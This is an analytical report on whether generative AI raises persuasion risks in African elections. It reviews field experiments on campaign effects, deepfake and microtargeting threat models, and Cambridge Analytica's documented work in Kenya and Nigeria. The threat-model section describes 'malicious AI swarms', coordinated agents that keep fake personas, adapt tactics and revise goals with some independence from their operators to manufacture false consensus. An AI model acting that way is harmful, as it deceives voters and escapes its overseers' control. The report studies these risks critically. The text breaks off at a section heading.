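# What African election campaigns show about the persuasion risks of generative AI

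## What claim is being tested, and why on African elections?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The kind that writes text and holds conversations is called a large language model, or LLM. Most people first heard of generative AI after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Nigeria elected a president less than three months later. Okolo (2024), in *African Democracy in the Era of Generative Disinformation*, thinks this was probably one of the first African elections to see a large amount of AI-made content. Fake endorsements from Hollywood actors and American presidents circulated, and hours before the vote people shared an audio clip in which a candidate seemed to be planning to rig it.

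Episodes like this feed a widespread fear that campaigns, governments and covert operators can now sway voters far more effectively than before. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey of eight countries in which 84 percent of people worried about AI-made fake content, and another in which 79 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

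African elections offer a long record for testing the claim. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes how political actors in several African countries ran networks of fake accounts well before ChatGPT, alongside paid influencers, political consultancies and pseudo-news sites. Since 2023, some operators have added AI. The continent has 54 countries with very different governments, languages and media, so a finding from Kenya may not hold in Mali.

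### What counts as uplift

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a public believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. A persuasion effect is the change in attitude or vote that a message causes, measured against people who did not receive it. Marginal uplift is the extra effect an actor gets with AI, compared with what the same actor, with the same money, goal and political connections, would achieve using human writers and ordinary editing software.

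A chatbot's persuasion effect is easily confused with its uplift, which is how much more it persuades than a human alternative. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 5,200 paid American participants to talk with a chatbot that argued for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, watch a video of a teacher making the same case, or watch something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points, so the chatbot had a large persuasion effect but almost no uplift over the video.

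Some of the trouble comes from the word "uplift", which has competing meanings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects them: the research organisation RAND means any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another. The paper also notes that "uplift" sounds positive, whereas a treatment effect can be negative or zero. In this report, uplift can also be negative or zero. It may well be negative for an operator who replaces a good Hausa copywriter with a model that writes clumsy Hausa.

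The size of any added risk depends on the baseline. In biosecurity, where uplift studies are most common, they usually compare people who have an AI system with people who have only internet access, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from threat actors who make little or no use of AI and estimates the change from there. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which concerns models that anyone can download, first identifies the threat, then establishes how bad it already is and what defences exist, and only then assesses what the technology adds. It also applies these steps to earlier analyses of misuse, and finds that the one on disinformation covered neither the existing defences nor any evidence of added risk.

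The baseline in an African election already includes party WhatsApp groups, people paid to post online, old photographs with new captions and, in some countries, the state broadcaster.

### From a message to a vote

A message has to pass through several stages before it changes an election result:

votes moved = electorate × share reached × share who pay attention × change in vote among them

Chen and colleagues take the idea behind the formula from the political scientist John Zaller, who in 1992 described persuasion as a two-step process in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. In the formula, "reached" includes people who hear the message second-hand, from a neighbour or a radio host, and "change in vote" includes a decision to stay at home.

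Suppose an operator's posts reach 20 percent of an electorate of 10 million. If 10 percent of those people pay attention, that is 200,000 people, and if one in a hundred of them changes their vote, the operator moves 2,000 votes. If the operator then uses an LLM to publish twice as many posts, but the same 200,000 people still spend the same few minutes a day on politics, the operator still moves 2,000 votes, because the extra posts compete with the old ones for that time.

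Cheap content can also help in a less obvious way, by freeing money for distribution. Suppose the operator has $100,000 and spends $10,000 on writers and $90,000 on advertisements and influencers. If a model writes for free, the operator can move the $10,000 to distribution, which buys at best one ninth more reach, or about 220 extra votes. If the writers had cost $90,000 instead, replacing them would have paid for ten times as much distribution. The case for worrying about bulk content therefore depends heavily on how real operators divide their budgets.

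Chen and colleagues did a similar calculation for the United States. They bought ads on Meta, the owner of Facebook, that offered people a dollar to talk with their chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 wrote at least two messages, so more than 99 percent dropped out at the attention stage. At that rate, advertising to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and, assuming each shifts opinion by five points, about 57,000 votes.

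They also put the cost of a persuaded voter at $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement, which looks like uplift for AI. But the comparison is lopsided, as they acknowledge. They assumed that a real advertisement has only 1 percent of the effect that the video had in the survey, the lowest guess among twelve experts they consulted, and applied no such discount to the chatbot. The median expert guessed 14 percent. With that number the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot looks expensive. (In both cases a "vote" is really a change of opinion on a policy question.)

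This formula does not cover some serious harms. People may stop trusting any news, or a rumour may start a riot without changing a vote. A count of votes moved is not evidence for or against these harms.

### Five threat models

The claim that AI will manipulate elections is too vague to test without a threat model, which states who would do harm, by what steps and with what result. Simon and Altay sort the common arguments into six categories. One is that voters will get wrong answers from chatbots they consult on their own. This report excludes that argument because it involves no manipulator, and the report tests persuasion by campaigns and operators. The remaining arguments, together with Schroeder and colleagues' concern about coordinated agents, reduce to five threat models.

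The simplest claim concerns cheaper content in bulk. A party or a paid operator uses an LLM to write and translate posts, comments and articles at almost no cost, covering more topics in more languages. If this moved votes, views and shares by real people outside the operator's own accounts should grow along with output. Small groups that could not previously afford such a campaign should also begin to run them. An increase in posts alone would show only that they had become cheaper to produce.

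More convincing conversation affects a different part of the formula, the change in vote among those who pay attention. The actor deploys a chatbot, which may pose as a person, that answers objections and adapts its replies. The voter has to agree to talk and keep talking. If this mattered in an election, a sizeable share of voters would have held such conversations, and they would have moved further than similar voters reached by an ordinary canvasser or advertisement.

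Another concern is personal targeting, in which a campaign that holds data on individual voters has a model write a separate appeal to each. For this to work, according to Simon and Altay, the data must be detailed and current, the tailored message must work better than a good general one, and it must reach the person it was written for. AI cuts the cost of writing the messages but not of delivering them. If targeting worked as people fear, neighbours would receive different messages from the same party, and parties with better data would outperform their rivals in the places where they used it, by more than their spending or local popularity could explain.

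In the most familiar scenario, someone releases a deepfake, an AI-made audio or video clip of something that never happened, too close to polling day for anyone to rebut it. If this works, we would expect some voters who heard and believed the clip to desert the candidate or stay at home, and more voters to do so where it circulated than where it did not. For there to be uplift, the clip must also do more damage than a cheapfake, which is genuine footage given a false context. A side effect is the liar's dividend, in which a politician caught on a real recording dismisses it as AI. If this works, we would expect politicians to escape the usual consequences of a scandal because voters accept the excuse.

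The newest worry is about coordinated AI agents. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents with lasting identities or roles that share information, adapt to how people respond, and pursue a common aim with some independence from their operators. They place it on a ladder of four levels:

1. People use models to produce content.
2. People direct a set of distinct fake personas.
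3. Agents adjust messages and targets across accounts, with less supervision.
4. Agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves.

This definition of a swarm excludes a flood of AI-written posts and a person who runs fifty accounts with an LLM's help. The fear is that swarms will create a false consensus, in which voters see many apparent neighbours agree and then conform or keep quiet. Signs of this in an election would include accounts that keep up a character for months, answer criticism and change tactics together, and surveys in which voters badly misjudge what their fellow citizens think. Schroeder and colleagues see no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale.

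### Who expects what

Okolo, who wrote her paper at the Brookings Institution, argues that generative AI poses severe threats to African democracy. African elections already suffer from disinformation, unrest, internet blackouts and ballot tampering, and she expects AI-made propaganda to make all of these worse. Automated moderation works poorly in many African languages, people with little media training spread falsehoods unintentionally, and fact-checkers often respond too late. Her evidence consists mainly of cases in which AI-made content, or content that people suspected of being AI-made, circulated around an election or a coup. None of these cases includes a measurement of the effect on votes, and she calls for research into impact, since most accounts of them are short news stories.

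Schroeder and colleagues make a related but more elaborate argument that limited regulation and fragile media may turn a local weakness into a wider democratic risk. Few people in many African countries are online, but those who are include the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders whose posts feed radio talk shows and conversation in the market. A false consensus online could therefore spread to people offline, losing along the way the clues that it was synthetic. In Mali, one of their two cases, many competing actors and weak gatekeepers leave openings for outsiders. In Ethiopia, the other, the government already organises a "media army" of paid activists and influencers, which AI might simply make cheaper to run. They present this as an analysis of future risks, not a finding about past elections.

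Benabid (2026), in *Disinformation in the Age of "AI" in Africa*, also regards AI as a multiplier of existing tensions. But he concedes that recycled images and rumours were enough to turn opinion against France after the 2023 coup in Niger, and that the effectiveness of disinformation does not yet systematically depend on technical sophistication.

That concession exposes a gap in the magnification argument, because weak institutions make a country more vulnerable to any falsehood, including those made without AI. Suppose that fragile media double the effect of every misleading message. If AI messages work 10 percent better than human ones, the added effect of using AI doubles too, but if they work no better, it stays at zero. Showing that Africa faces a special danger from AI therefore requires evidence that its weaknesses help AI-made falsehoods more than human-made ones. Language might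 be one such weakness, if models can write a language before platforms can moderate it, but this is still a hypothesis.

Simon and Altay think that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. Their argument follows the stages of the formula above. Attention is the "main bottleneck" because false content has no effect until somebody sees it, and voters are already swamped with messages during a campaign. The internet already holds plenty of misinformation, so more of it matters only where demand is unmet. Better quality also adds little, because people accept a story for its source and its fit with what they already believe, and crude fakes work well enough. Their argument is supported by a large body of research, much of it American, that finds political advertising has small effects or none.

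Simon and Altay limit their claims to broadly democratic systems, and say that only some of them may apply to autocracies. They also allow that AI content could have a stronger impact where few other messages circulate, and that flooding becomes a concern when people are unsure whom to trust. Both conditions hold in parts of Africa. Their point that mainstream outlets have used AI with restraint refers to Western democracies, and offers little reassurance where the government controls the main outlet and wants to mislead. Their point about attention seems more likely to hold, since people in Africa have no more hours in the day than people elsewhere.

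A middle position between alarm and doubt is that operators will gain speed and scale but no new powers. Schroeder and colleagues hold a version of this view for the near term, so they do not fully belong with the alarmed. They expect hybrid operations to come well before autonomous swarms. Local strategists and influencers would supply judgement, credibility and access to accounts, while models would supply translation, variation and volume. If this view is right, familiar operators should be pushing familiar stories with fewer staff, and unknown groups should not suddenly be winning audiences they could never win before.

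It also matters who runs disinformation campaigns. Okolo cites the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a Washington research centre, which found foreign sponsors behind 60 percent of the campaigns it analysed. Benabid, relying on research from the United Nations University, says domestic politicians play the central part, above all at election time. Both can be right, since the first finding covers disinformation campaigns in general and the second concerns elections. But foreign and domestic actors stand to gain different things from generative AI. A ruling party already reaches voters through officials, broadcasters and rallies, so it would gain mostly from better persuasion. A foreign operator would still have to buy or borrow an audience, even with a model that writes well.

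### What African elections can and cannot settle

African elections are useful for this test mainly because so much of the record predates LLMs. Measuring uplift requires comparing operations that use AI with operations that don't, and the record contains many earlier operations for that comparison. The Africa Center's analysis covers hundreds of campaigns, 43 percent of them aimed at West Africa, 20 percent at East Africa and the rest at southern, central and northern Africa. Nigerian parties were already using local WhatsApp groups intensively in 2019. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts, and the government responded by blocking Facebook.

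Regimes also vary, from competitive democracies to military juntas, so researchers can compare how much the same tool does in different settings. Schroeder and colleagues note that platforms have rarely made African contexts a priority, which makes an operator's failure there harder to attribute to moderation. They chose Mali as a "most likely" case, a place where AI-enabled manipulation could have especially serious consequences. If AI adds little even where almost nobody removes fake accounts, there is less reason to fear it in countries with stronger moderation. The test is imperfect because low connectivity works against operators even though weak moderation helps them. Only about 36 percent of people in the region were online in 2025.

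The record of influence operations has serious gaps. These operations are secret, so the record includes only those that were caught, which are probably the clumsier ones. This bias is worst for AI agents, because their advantage would be that they don't look coordinated. Published totals can also overstate growth, since a rise in detected operations may reflect better detection.

Rigged counts pose a different problem because the formula ends with the number of votes moved, and where officials alter the tally, the declared result doesn't show how people voted, let alone why. A ruling party that can alter the count also has less need to persuade voters.

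Few studies have measured effects on African voters. Schroeder and colleagues cite a systematic review of English-language research on AI and disinformation, which found that the research focused heavily on American events and included little on Africa. Most African case reports establish that a clip or a network existed, but fewer establish who saw it, and almost none compare voters who saw it with voters who did not. Future elections will not provide this comparison on their own, because once every party uses LLMs, no unexposed group remains. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls this problem contamination when it occurs in a trial.

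Finally, the models have improved since most of the cases took place. Nigeria's 2023 campaign used the tools of early 2023, and much stronger chatbots have since replaced even the 2024 and early 2025 ones that Chen and colleagues tested. An AI operation that failed in 2023 is weak evidence about what a 2026 model could do in conversation. Evidence about reach stays relevant for longer, because a better model does not make it cheaper to get a message onto a phone or a village radio. That evidence would become outdated too if large numbers of voters began to discuss politics with chatbots of their own accord. Growing everyday use is the main reason Chen and colleagues give for expecting the risk to rise.

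## How far do campaign messages move votes in African elections?

The most reliable evidence of what campaigners achieve without AI comes from field experiments. Researchers choose at random which voters or villages receive a message during a real election, then compare their votes with everyone else's. They have run such experiments in African elections since at least 2001. Short factual messages about politicians moved few votes or none. Village meetings and filmed debates seem to have moved several votes in every hundred, though with wide margins of error.

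### Facts about politicians

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on the largest project, Metaketa I, a set of coordinated trials in Benin, Burkina Faso, Uganda (which had two), Brazil and Mexico. In the two months before an election, each team gave individual voters objective facts about politicians by flyer, text message or video. In Benin, voters learned whether their representative took part in the National Assembly more or less than other deputies. In Burkina Faso, they learned about the quality of local public services. One team in Uganda told voters about irregularities in local budgets, and the other described candidates' policy positions and professional experience. The teams registered their hypotheses in advance and agreed to publish whatever they found.

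The same fact can help or hurt a politician, depending on what the voter believed before. Most of the teams therefore asked voters for their opinions first, and counted a fact as good news if it was better than the voter expected and bad news if it was worse. Voters had a lot to learn, since their prior beliefs were almost uncorrelated with politicians' actual records (a correlation of 0.05).

In the pooled sample of 24,007 people, good news raised the incumbent's support by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of −2.0 to 3.2. The estimate for bad news was also a rise, of 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5), although bad news should have lowered support. The effect on vote choice was not significant in any single country, and the pooled effect on turnout was also indistinguishable from zero. Dunning and colleagues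 then reran the analysis in 18,886 variations, and fewer than 1 percent produced a significant effect on vote choice.

These intervals are wide for an election. The trials could reliably detect only a change of about five percentage points in the vote, so they could have missed a true effect of two or three points.

The facts did so little partly because some voters did not understand them, but more importantly because people who received them did not, on average, change their opinion of the politicians' honesty or effort. Dunning and colleagues also checked the familiar explanations that voters ignore bad news about a politician who shares their ethnic group or party or does them favours, or that they distrust the source. None of these factors made a measurable difference in the pooled data, although the check on source credibility was not part of the registered plan. Ethnicity may still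 decide how many people vote, but voters with no ethnic tie to the incumbent seem to have ignored the facts too.

One of the Ugandan trials may show when facts do influence votes. Text messages about budget irregularities affected votes for district councillors but not for the more prominent district chairpersons, plausibly because voters had heard little about their councillors from anyone else.

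### Promises and ethnic ties

Voters in Benin responded much more strongly to campaigns that promised them material favours. For *Clientelism and Voting Behavior*, Wantchekon (2003) persuaded four parties to vary their campaigns by village before the March 2001 presidential election, in eight districts that were each dominated by a single candidate. One village in each district heard a purely clientelist campaign, which offered favours in return for votes. Another heard only about national policy, and the remaining villages got the usual mixture. For three months, pairs of one party activist and one researcher made home visits of about half an hour and held public meetings of about two hours.

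Saka Lafia was the candidate in Perere, a northern district. In the clientelist village, the team introduced him as the only candidate from the Bariba, the ethnic group that more than 90 percent of the residents belonged to, and promised schools, roads and government jobs for Bariba people. In the policy village, the team presented him as an opposition candidate who would reform health care and education nationwide, fight corruption and promote peace between ethnic groups. Lafia won 81 percent of the vote in the clientelist village, 25 percent in the policy village and 58 percent in the comparison villages.

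Perere was the extreme case. Across the eight districts, the parties' candidates averaged 84 percent of the vote in the clientelist villages, 69 percent in the policy villages and 74 percent in the rest. Candidates won a larger share in the clientelist village than in the policy village in all eight districts, although in two the gap was one percentage point.

Wantchekon's published standard errors make the sample look larger than it is, because they treat the 60 or so people surveyed in each village as independent, although the whole village experienced the same campaign. If each district counts as one observation, the gain from clientelism over an ordinary campaign in the official results is 10 points, with an interval of about −1.5 to 21.5. The gap between the clientelist and policy villages is 16 points, with an interval of about 1 to 31. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that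 clientelist appeals beat policy appeals, and weaker evidence about how far they beat ordinary campaigns.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of ethnicity and patronage, because the clientelist message contained both. Women responded better than men to policy messages in several of the comparisons. Wantchekon had expected this because government jobs mostly went to men; in 1997, women held 18 percent of lower-level public jobs in Benin. People who followed the mass media or belonged to social organisations were also less receptive to clientelism, according to the research network J-PAL in *Measuring the Impact of Clientelism on Voter Behavior in Benin*.

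Whether voters believe a promise of jobs also depends on who makes it. Wantchekon gives the example of an incumbent and a challenger who both promise to hire five people from a district. The incumbent can hire two of them before the vote and promise to hire the other three afterwards, which gives voters good reason to believe him. An LLM could write a tailored promise for every village in Benin, but it could not make those promises more credible by hiring people before the vote.

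### Watching the candidates

Ethnic loyalty was strong in Sierra Leone too, where 89 percent of voters in one exit poll had chosen the parliamentary candidate of the party historically linked to their ethnic group. Some voters still changed their minds after watching a debate. For *Debates* (2018), Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster helped a media organisation film debates between candidates in 14 constituencies before the 2012 election. They randomly chose which of 224 polling centres in those constituencies would host a public screening. The screenings took place one to five weeks before the vote and typically drew a couple of hundred people.

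The candidate whom an expert panel judged the best debater gained 3.5 points in the official returns (standard error 1.6, 95 percent interval about 0.4 to 6.6). Voters also learned a good deal. For example, the share who could name the first spending priority of one main party's candidate rose from 14 to 29 percent.

Most of the movement seems to have come from the minority of voters who had a reason to change their vote. Among voters whose ethnic group traditionally backed the debate winner's party, 81 percent of the sample, the winner gained only 1.6 points (standard error 1.4), since nearly all of them already supported that candidate. Among the 7 percent whose group traditionally backed the rival party, the gain was 10.6 points (standard error 7.5). In the one constituency where the audience thought the local underdog had won, that candidate gained 19.1 points (standard error 11.0). These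 three estimates are noisy, and Bidwell and colleagues did not plan the comparisons in advance. The pattern still fits the Ugandan result, because voters learn more from a strong performance by a candidate they had dismissed than from one by a favourite.

A second experiment tested which parts of a debate influence voters. Researchers gave individual voters a tablet that played either the whole debate, a five-minute clip of the candidates chatting about their families and hobbies, or a radio-style report of their policies and qualifications. The report taught people almost as much about politics as the debate did, but only the debate appeared to win votes for the best performer. Voters may need to connect a policy to a person before they act on it, but the estimated effect was less than one and a half times its standard error, which is too imprecise to be conclusive.

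The evidence is mixed on whether information works better when a community receives it together. People often say it does, because neighbours discuss the information and know that everyone else has heard it. Bidwell and colleagues found that group screenings taught people more than private viewing, but the effect on votes for the debate winner was about the same. In Metaketa I, three teams tried both public and private delivery. Public delivery of good news produced a large gain on average, but a single trial accounted for most of it. Public delivery of bad news had no significant effect.

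The Ugandan trial on policy positions and experience covered similar content to the Sierra Leonean debates. A separate analysis of the trial, also preregistered, found some movement towards opposition candidates. This is compatible with the null result above, which concerned only whether good or bad news changed support for incumbents.

Candidates reacted to the Sierra Leonean screenings by visiting those communities more often, an average of 1.2 times instead of once, and the value of the gifts voters reported receiving also rose. Some of the effect of the public screenings may therefore have come from this extra campaigning, which would have been much harder to aim at people who watched alone on a tablet.

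The road show would not have changed who won any of the 14 races. It visited about a quarter of the polling centres in each constituency. Even if every voter at those centres had attended and shifted by 19 points, the largest estimate, the constituency-wide shift would have been under 5 points. The closest race had a margin of 14 points.

### Getting people to the polls

A campaign can also win votes by persuading its supporters to turn up. *Voter Mobilization and Trust in Electoral Institutions* (Marx, Pons and Suri, 2017) describes the biggest experiment of this kind. Before Kenya's 2013 general election, the electoral commission sent 11 million text messages to almost 2 million registered voters, six each over the last six days of the campaign. Some messages only urged people to vote, some explained the offices at stake, and some described the commission's efforts to run a fair election.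 The researchers randomised by polling station across 12,160 stations, including those where voters were sent no messages.

In polling stations where the commission texted every number it had on file from Safaricom, Kenya's dominant phone company, official turnout rose by 0.3 percentage points. This effect was statistically significant, but only an experiment of this size could have detected it. Marx and colleagues found no significant change in turnout where the commission texted half of the numbers. Vote shares did not change in either group.

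About 56 percent of registered voters in these stations had a listed number. If the texts affected only the people who received them, a 0.3-point increase across the station means an increase of roughly half a point among those texted. At that rate, texting a million people would produce about 5,000 extra voters, or one for every 1,100 messages.

The messages also reduced trust in the electoral commission. Eight months later, trust was 4 points lower in the fully texted stations than in the comparison stations. The commission had promised a transparent election, but its voter-identification devices and its system for transmitting results broke down across much of the country. Marx and colleagues think the texts showed voters how capable the commission was, which made the failures look less like incompetence and more like bias. The loss of trust was greater among people from ethnic groups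 on the losing side. So even a well-meant message from an official sender can damage trust in an election without changing anyone's choice of candidate.

Turnout rose much more in Mozambique. *Is Information Power?* (Aker, Collier and Vicente 2013) compared three interventions across 161 polling locations before the October 2009 election. One combined an official leaflet with text messages about voting. Another invited people to text reports of electoral problems to a hotline, then sent verified reports back to participants. The third distributed a free independent newspaper that carried voter education. Each raised official turnout by about 5 percentage points. These effects were significant at the 5 percent level, but with a sample this small, the true effects could be considerably smaller or larger.

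Several differences could explain the gap with Kenya. Turnout was 44 percent in the Mozambican comparison locations and 88 percent in Kenya, so Mozambique had far more non-voters to mobilise. Field staff in Mozambique also went door to door with leaflets and newspapers, and neighbours noticed. In the newspaper areas, turnout apparently rose at least as much among people the researchers had not targeted as among those they had.

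In Mozambique, some neutral messages encouraging everyone to vote helped President Armando Guebuza. His vote share rose by about 5 points where people received the leaflet and texts, and by 4 points where they received the newspaper, although the newspaper estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The hotline had no significant effect on his share. Aker and colleagues offer two explanations. Communities may have expected rewards for a high turnout in favour of Guebuza's party, FRELIMO, which dominated the country and controlled local favours. Or voters may have associated cheerful official material about the election with the government.

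### How American campaigns compare

American researchers have run many more of these experiments, and their results are more precise. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine new experiments of their own. They conclude that the best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact in US general elections is zero. The existing studies gave these averages:

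| US contest and timing | Effect on vote, in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

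Their explanation is that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and most choose by party label. Campaign contact seems to work better in primaries and referendums, where voters have no party label to go by.

There are exceptions even in general elections. In one of the two late-campaign studies with a significant result, the candidate knocked on doors in person. In the other, the campaign first surveyed voters individually to find those it might persuade. Summarising their own experiments, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that one canvassing organisation ran early trials to find out which voters were responding. In one state, using those results to choose whom to visit gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. The organisation needed experiments to find these people, which is much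 more demanding than buying a database. The Kenyan and Nigerian campaigns that relied on voter data are a separate case.

The theory applies quite well to African elections. Ethnicity and region influence votes in Sierra Leone much as party labels do in the United States, and the debates barely moved voters who already had an ethnic reason to support the winner. Metaketa I's result also resembles the American one, but its interval of roughly three points either side of zero is about seven times as wide. African trials therefore have not shown that campaign messages are as weak there as in the United States.

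Where African results do differ from American ones, this seems to be partly because voters have few other sources of information. Only one in four Sierra Leonean voters could name any of an MP's responsibilities, and fewer than one in ten owned a television. The debates there still affected votes up to five weeks later, whereas the effects of contacting American voters early in a campaign had faded by the time researchers measured again. Benin's results differ because the clientelist campaign there offered jobs and local projects, which American campaigners rarely offer on the doorstep.

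### From small effects to small AI risk

Much of this record supports Simon and Altay's sceptical case, which relies partly on the small effects of political advertising. If human-written messages barely move votes, better-written ones have only a small effect to improve on. Suppose a party texts 2 million people and changes the behaviour of one in two hundred, which is 10,000 votes. If an LLM makes the texts 20 percent more effective, that adds 2,000 votes.

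This argument mostly holds for one-way messages of the kind tested. Voters in Metaketa I received clear facts that many had not known, and their opinion of the politicians stayed the same, so more fluent wording would probably not have helped much. The Benin experiment complicates this a little, since two messages for the same candidate produced very different results. But the messages differed in what they offered rather than in their wording, and the party's local activists already knew that villagers wanted jobs and roads. An outsider who did not know this would have more to gain from a model that could provide this information.

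All of these trials are limited because the Metaketa researchers committed themselves to truthful, non-partisan information, whereas a covert operator can invent a scandal. No ethical researcher would spread lies in a real election, so there is little direct evidence on whether lies work better. True reports of misspent money did not move most voters, which gives some reason to doubt that a false report would do more, unless it were far more shocking or easier to grasp.

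The trials reached a fraction of the electorate, and Dunning and colleagues say they cannot rule out larger effects from a much bigger campaign. But rivals would also respond to a big campaign, as the Sierra Leonean candidates responded to a few film screenings. If every party adopts the same tools, part of each party's gain may cancel out.

The argument is weaker for conversation. Most of the African trials sent voters something to read or watch, so voters could not raise objections and get answers. The Benin campaign, which did involve regular discussion, produced some of the largest differences. That does not prove that discussion was the cause, because both the clientelist and the policy villages held discussions and only the clientelist villages leaned towards a gain. In the United States, Kalla and Broockman's own experiments tested face-to-face conversations with trained canvassers,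 and late in a general election those usually persuaded nobody either. Chatbots have done better in survey experiments, but the 13-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured concerned a policy question, which is more like a ballot measure than a choice between two familiar parties. A chatbot that argues about a well-known president might have as little effect as the canvassers did.

Small effects are also less reassuring for turnout, because they matter more in a close race. In Kenya's 2013 presidential election, Uhuru Kenyatta won 50.07 percent of the vote, avoiding a second round by fewer than 10,000 votes. If texts raised turnout among recipients by half a percentage point, sending them to 2 million of his supporters would have produced about 10,000 extra votes. This assumes that a partisan text works as well as an official one, which nobody tested. These experiments also did not try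 to discourage people from voting, for example with a false report that voting had been postponed.

It is less clear what AI would add to such a campaign. A person can write "please vote on Monday" in a few seconds, and the cost is in obtaining the phone numbers and sending the texts. AI might help with translation. The Kenyan commission sent all its messages in English, and an LLM could have translated them into voters' first languages, if it wrote those languages well. We don't know whether this would have raised turnout further.

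The inference from small effects is least safe in races where voters know little about the candidates. The results for Ugandan councillors, the Sierra Leonean underdog and American primaries all point this way, though none is strong alone. Party primaries deserve particular attention in countries with regional strongholds, because the primary may decide who gets the seat and voters can't use party labels to choose. Such contests are numerous and small, so few candidates can pay for research and a writer. Cheap content could give a candidate a message that would otherwise not exist, so the right comparison would be with no campaign material rather than with the work of a competent human copywriter. The candidate would still have to get the message to voters.

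## Did data-driven campaigning in Kenya and Nigeria change how people voted?

Nobody knows whether data-driven campaigning changed how people voted in Kenya and Nigeria, because nobody compared the voters these campaigns contacted with similar voters they didn't contact. Data-driven campaigning uses voter data, polling and online tracking to decide whom to contact and what to say. Microtargeting is a narrower form that sends different messages to small groups or individuals. Foreign consultants have sold both to politicians in the two countries since at least 2013. Journalists, former employees and a British regulator have exposed much of what the politicians got, which seems to have been mostly polling, branding and attack advertising, with some hacking and much less data science than the consultants advertised.

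### What Cambridge Analytica did

SCL, a British political consultancy better known by its brand name, Cambridge Analytica, worked for Uhuru Kenyatta in Kenya's 2013 and 2017 elections and for Nigeria's president, Goodluck Jonathan, in 2015. It became notorious in March 2018, after newspapers revealed that it had acquired data on millions of American Facebook users. That month the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed hidden-camera footage of Mark Turnbull, a managing director, describing the firm's work for Kenyatta. According to the German broadcaster DW, he said the firm had written the manifesto and, he thought, all the speeches, and had "staged the whole thing".

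Turnbull believed he was talking to a client. His boss, Alexander Nix, told British MPs three months later that the two of them had been guilty of "hyperbole" in their eagerness for a contract, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). By then Nix had every reason to play down the firm's work, so his denials deserve as much caution as Turnbull's boasts. The evidence for each activity varies a good deal:

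| Election | Activity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya 2013 | Interviews with 47,000 voters | Firm's claim |
| Kenya 2013 and 2017 | Manifesto, speeches, two rebrandings of the party | Salesman's claim |
| Kenya 2017 | "Branding" for the ruling party | Documented (party's admission) |
| Kenya 2017 | Management of the party's website | Documented (outside investigation) |
| Kenya 2017 | Voter surveys | Witnesses' allegation |
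| Nigeria 2015 | Advertising and marketing for Jonathan | Documented (SCL's admission) |
| Nigeria 2015 | Use of an opponent's hacked emails and medical records | Witnesses' allegation, which SCL denied |
| Nigeria 2015 | Distribution of a violent video | Witness's allegation, which Nix denied |

Kenya's ruling Jubilee party said it had hired an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica for branding, according to Africanews' *Kenya's ruling party says it hired Cambridge Analytica affiliate for branding* (2018). Privacy International, a British charity, had already found evidence of a larger role. In its *Texas Media Company Hired By Trump Created Kenyan President's Viral 'Anonymous' Attack*, current and former employees describe survey work and the management of Kenyatta's image. At least three of the firm's staff ran Jubilee's website, and two could still log in to it in October 2017. The charity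 put the firm's fee at $6 million, a figure the BBC repeated and the firm would not discuss.

The BBC and Global Voices' *Data and Democracy* (2017) both put the number of interviews for 2013 at 47,000. If that is right, the firm had an excellent opinion poll. The interviews would average 1,000 in each of Kenya's 47 counties, enough to estimate a county's opinion to within about three percentage points. They would average about 160 in each of the 290 parliamentary constituencies, with a margin of about eight points. A party could use such a poll to decide which issues to stress in which region, but it would learn nothing about any individual voter who had not been interviewed.

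The firm probably had little else to work with in 2013. Christopher Wylie, who later turned whistleblower, became SCL's research director that June, three months after Kenya voted. He told MPs that SCL had no data assets before he arrived (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). The Facebook data came later, under a contract signed in June 2014, and the part that SCL received covered about 30 million American voters. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), concluded that the firm could not have used this data in the Brexit referendum because it covered Americans. The same reasoning applies to Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017.

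Claims about the firm have nevertheless become more certain as they have been repeated. Effoduh (2024), in *The Role and Potential of Artificial Intelligence in Extremist Fuelled Election Misinformation*, states as fact that the firm played a "dominant role" in Kenyatta's campaigns by harvesting citizens' data and spreading fake news. The public evidence supports a substantial role in branding and research, but the main source for the claim of dominance is Turnbull.

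### The anonymous attack ads

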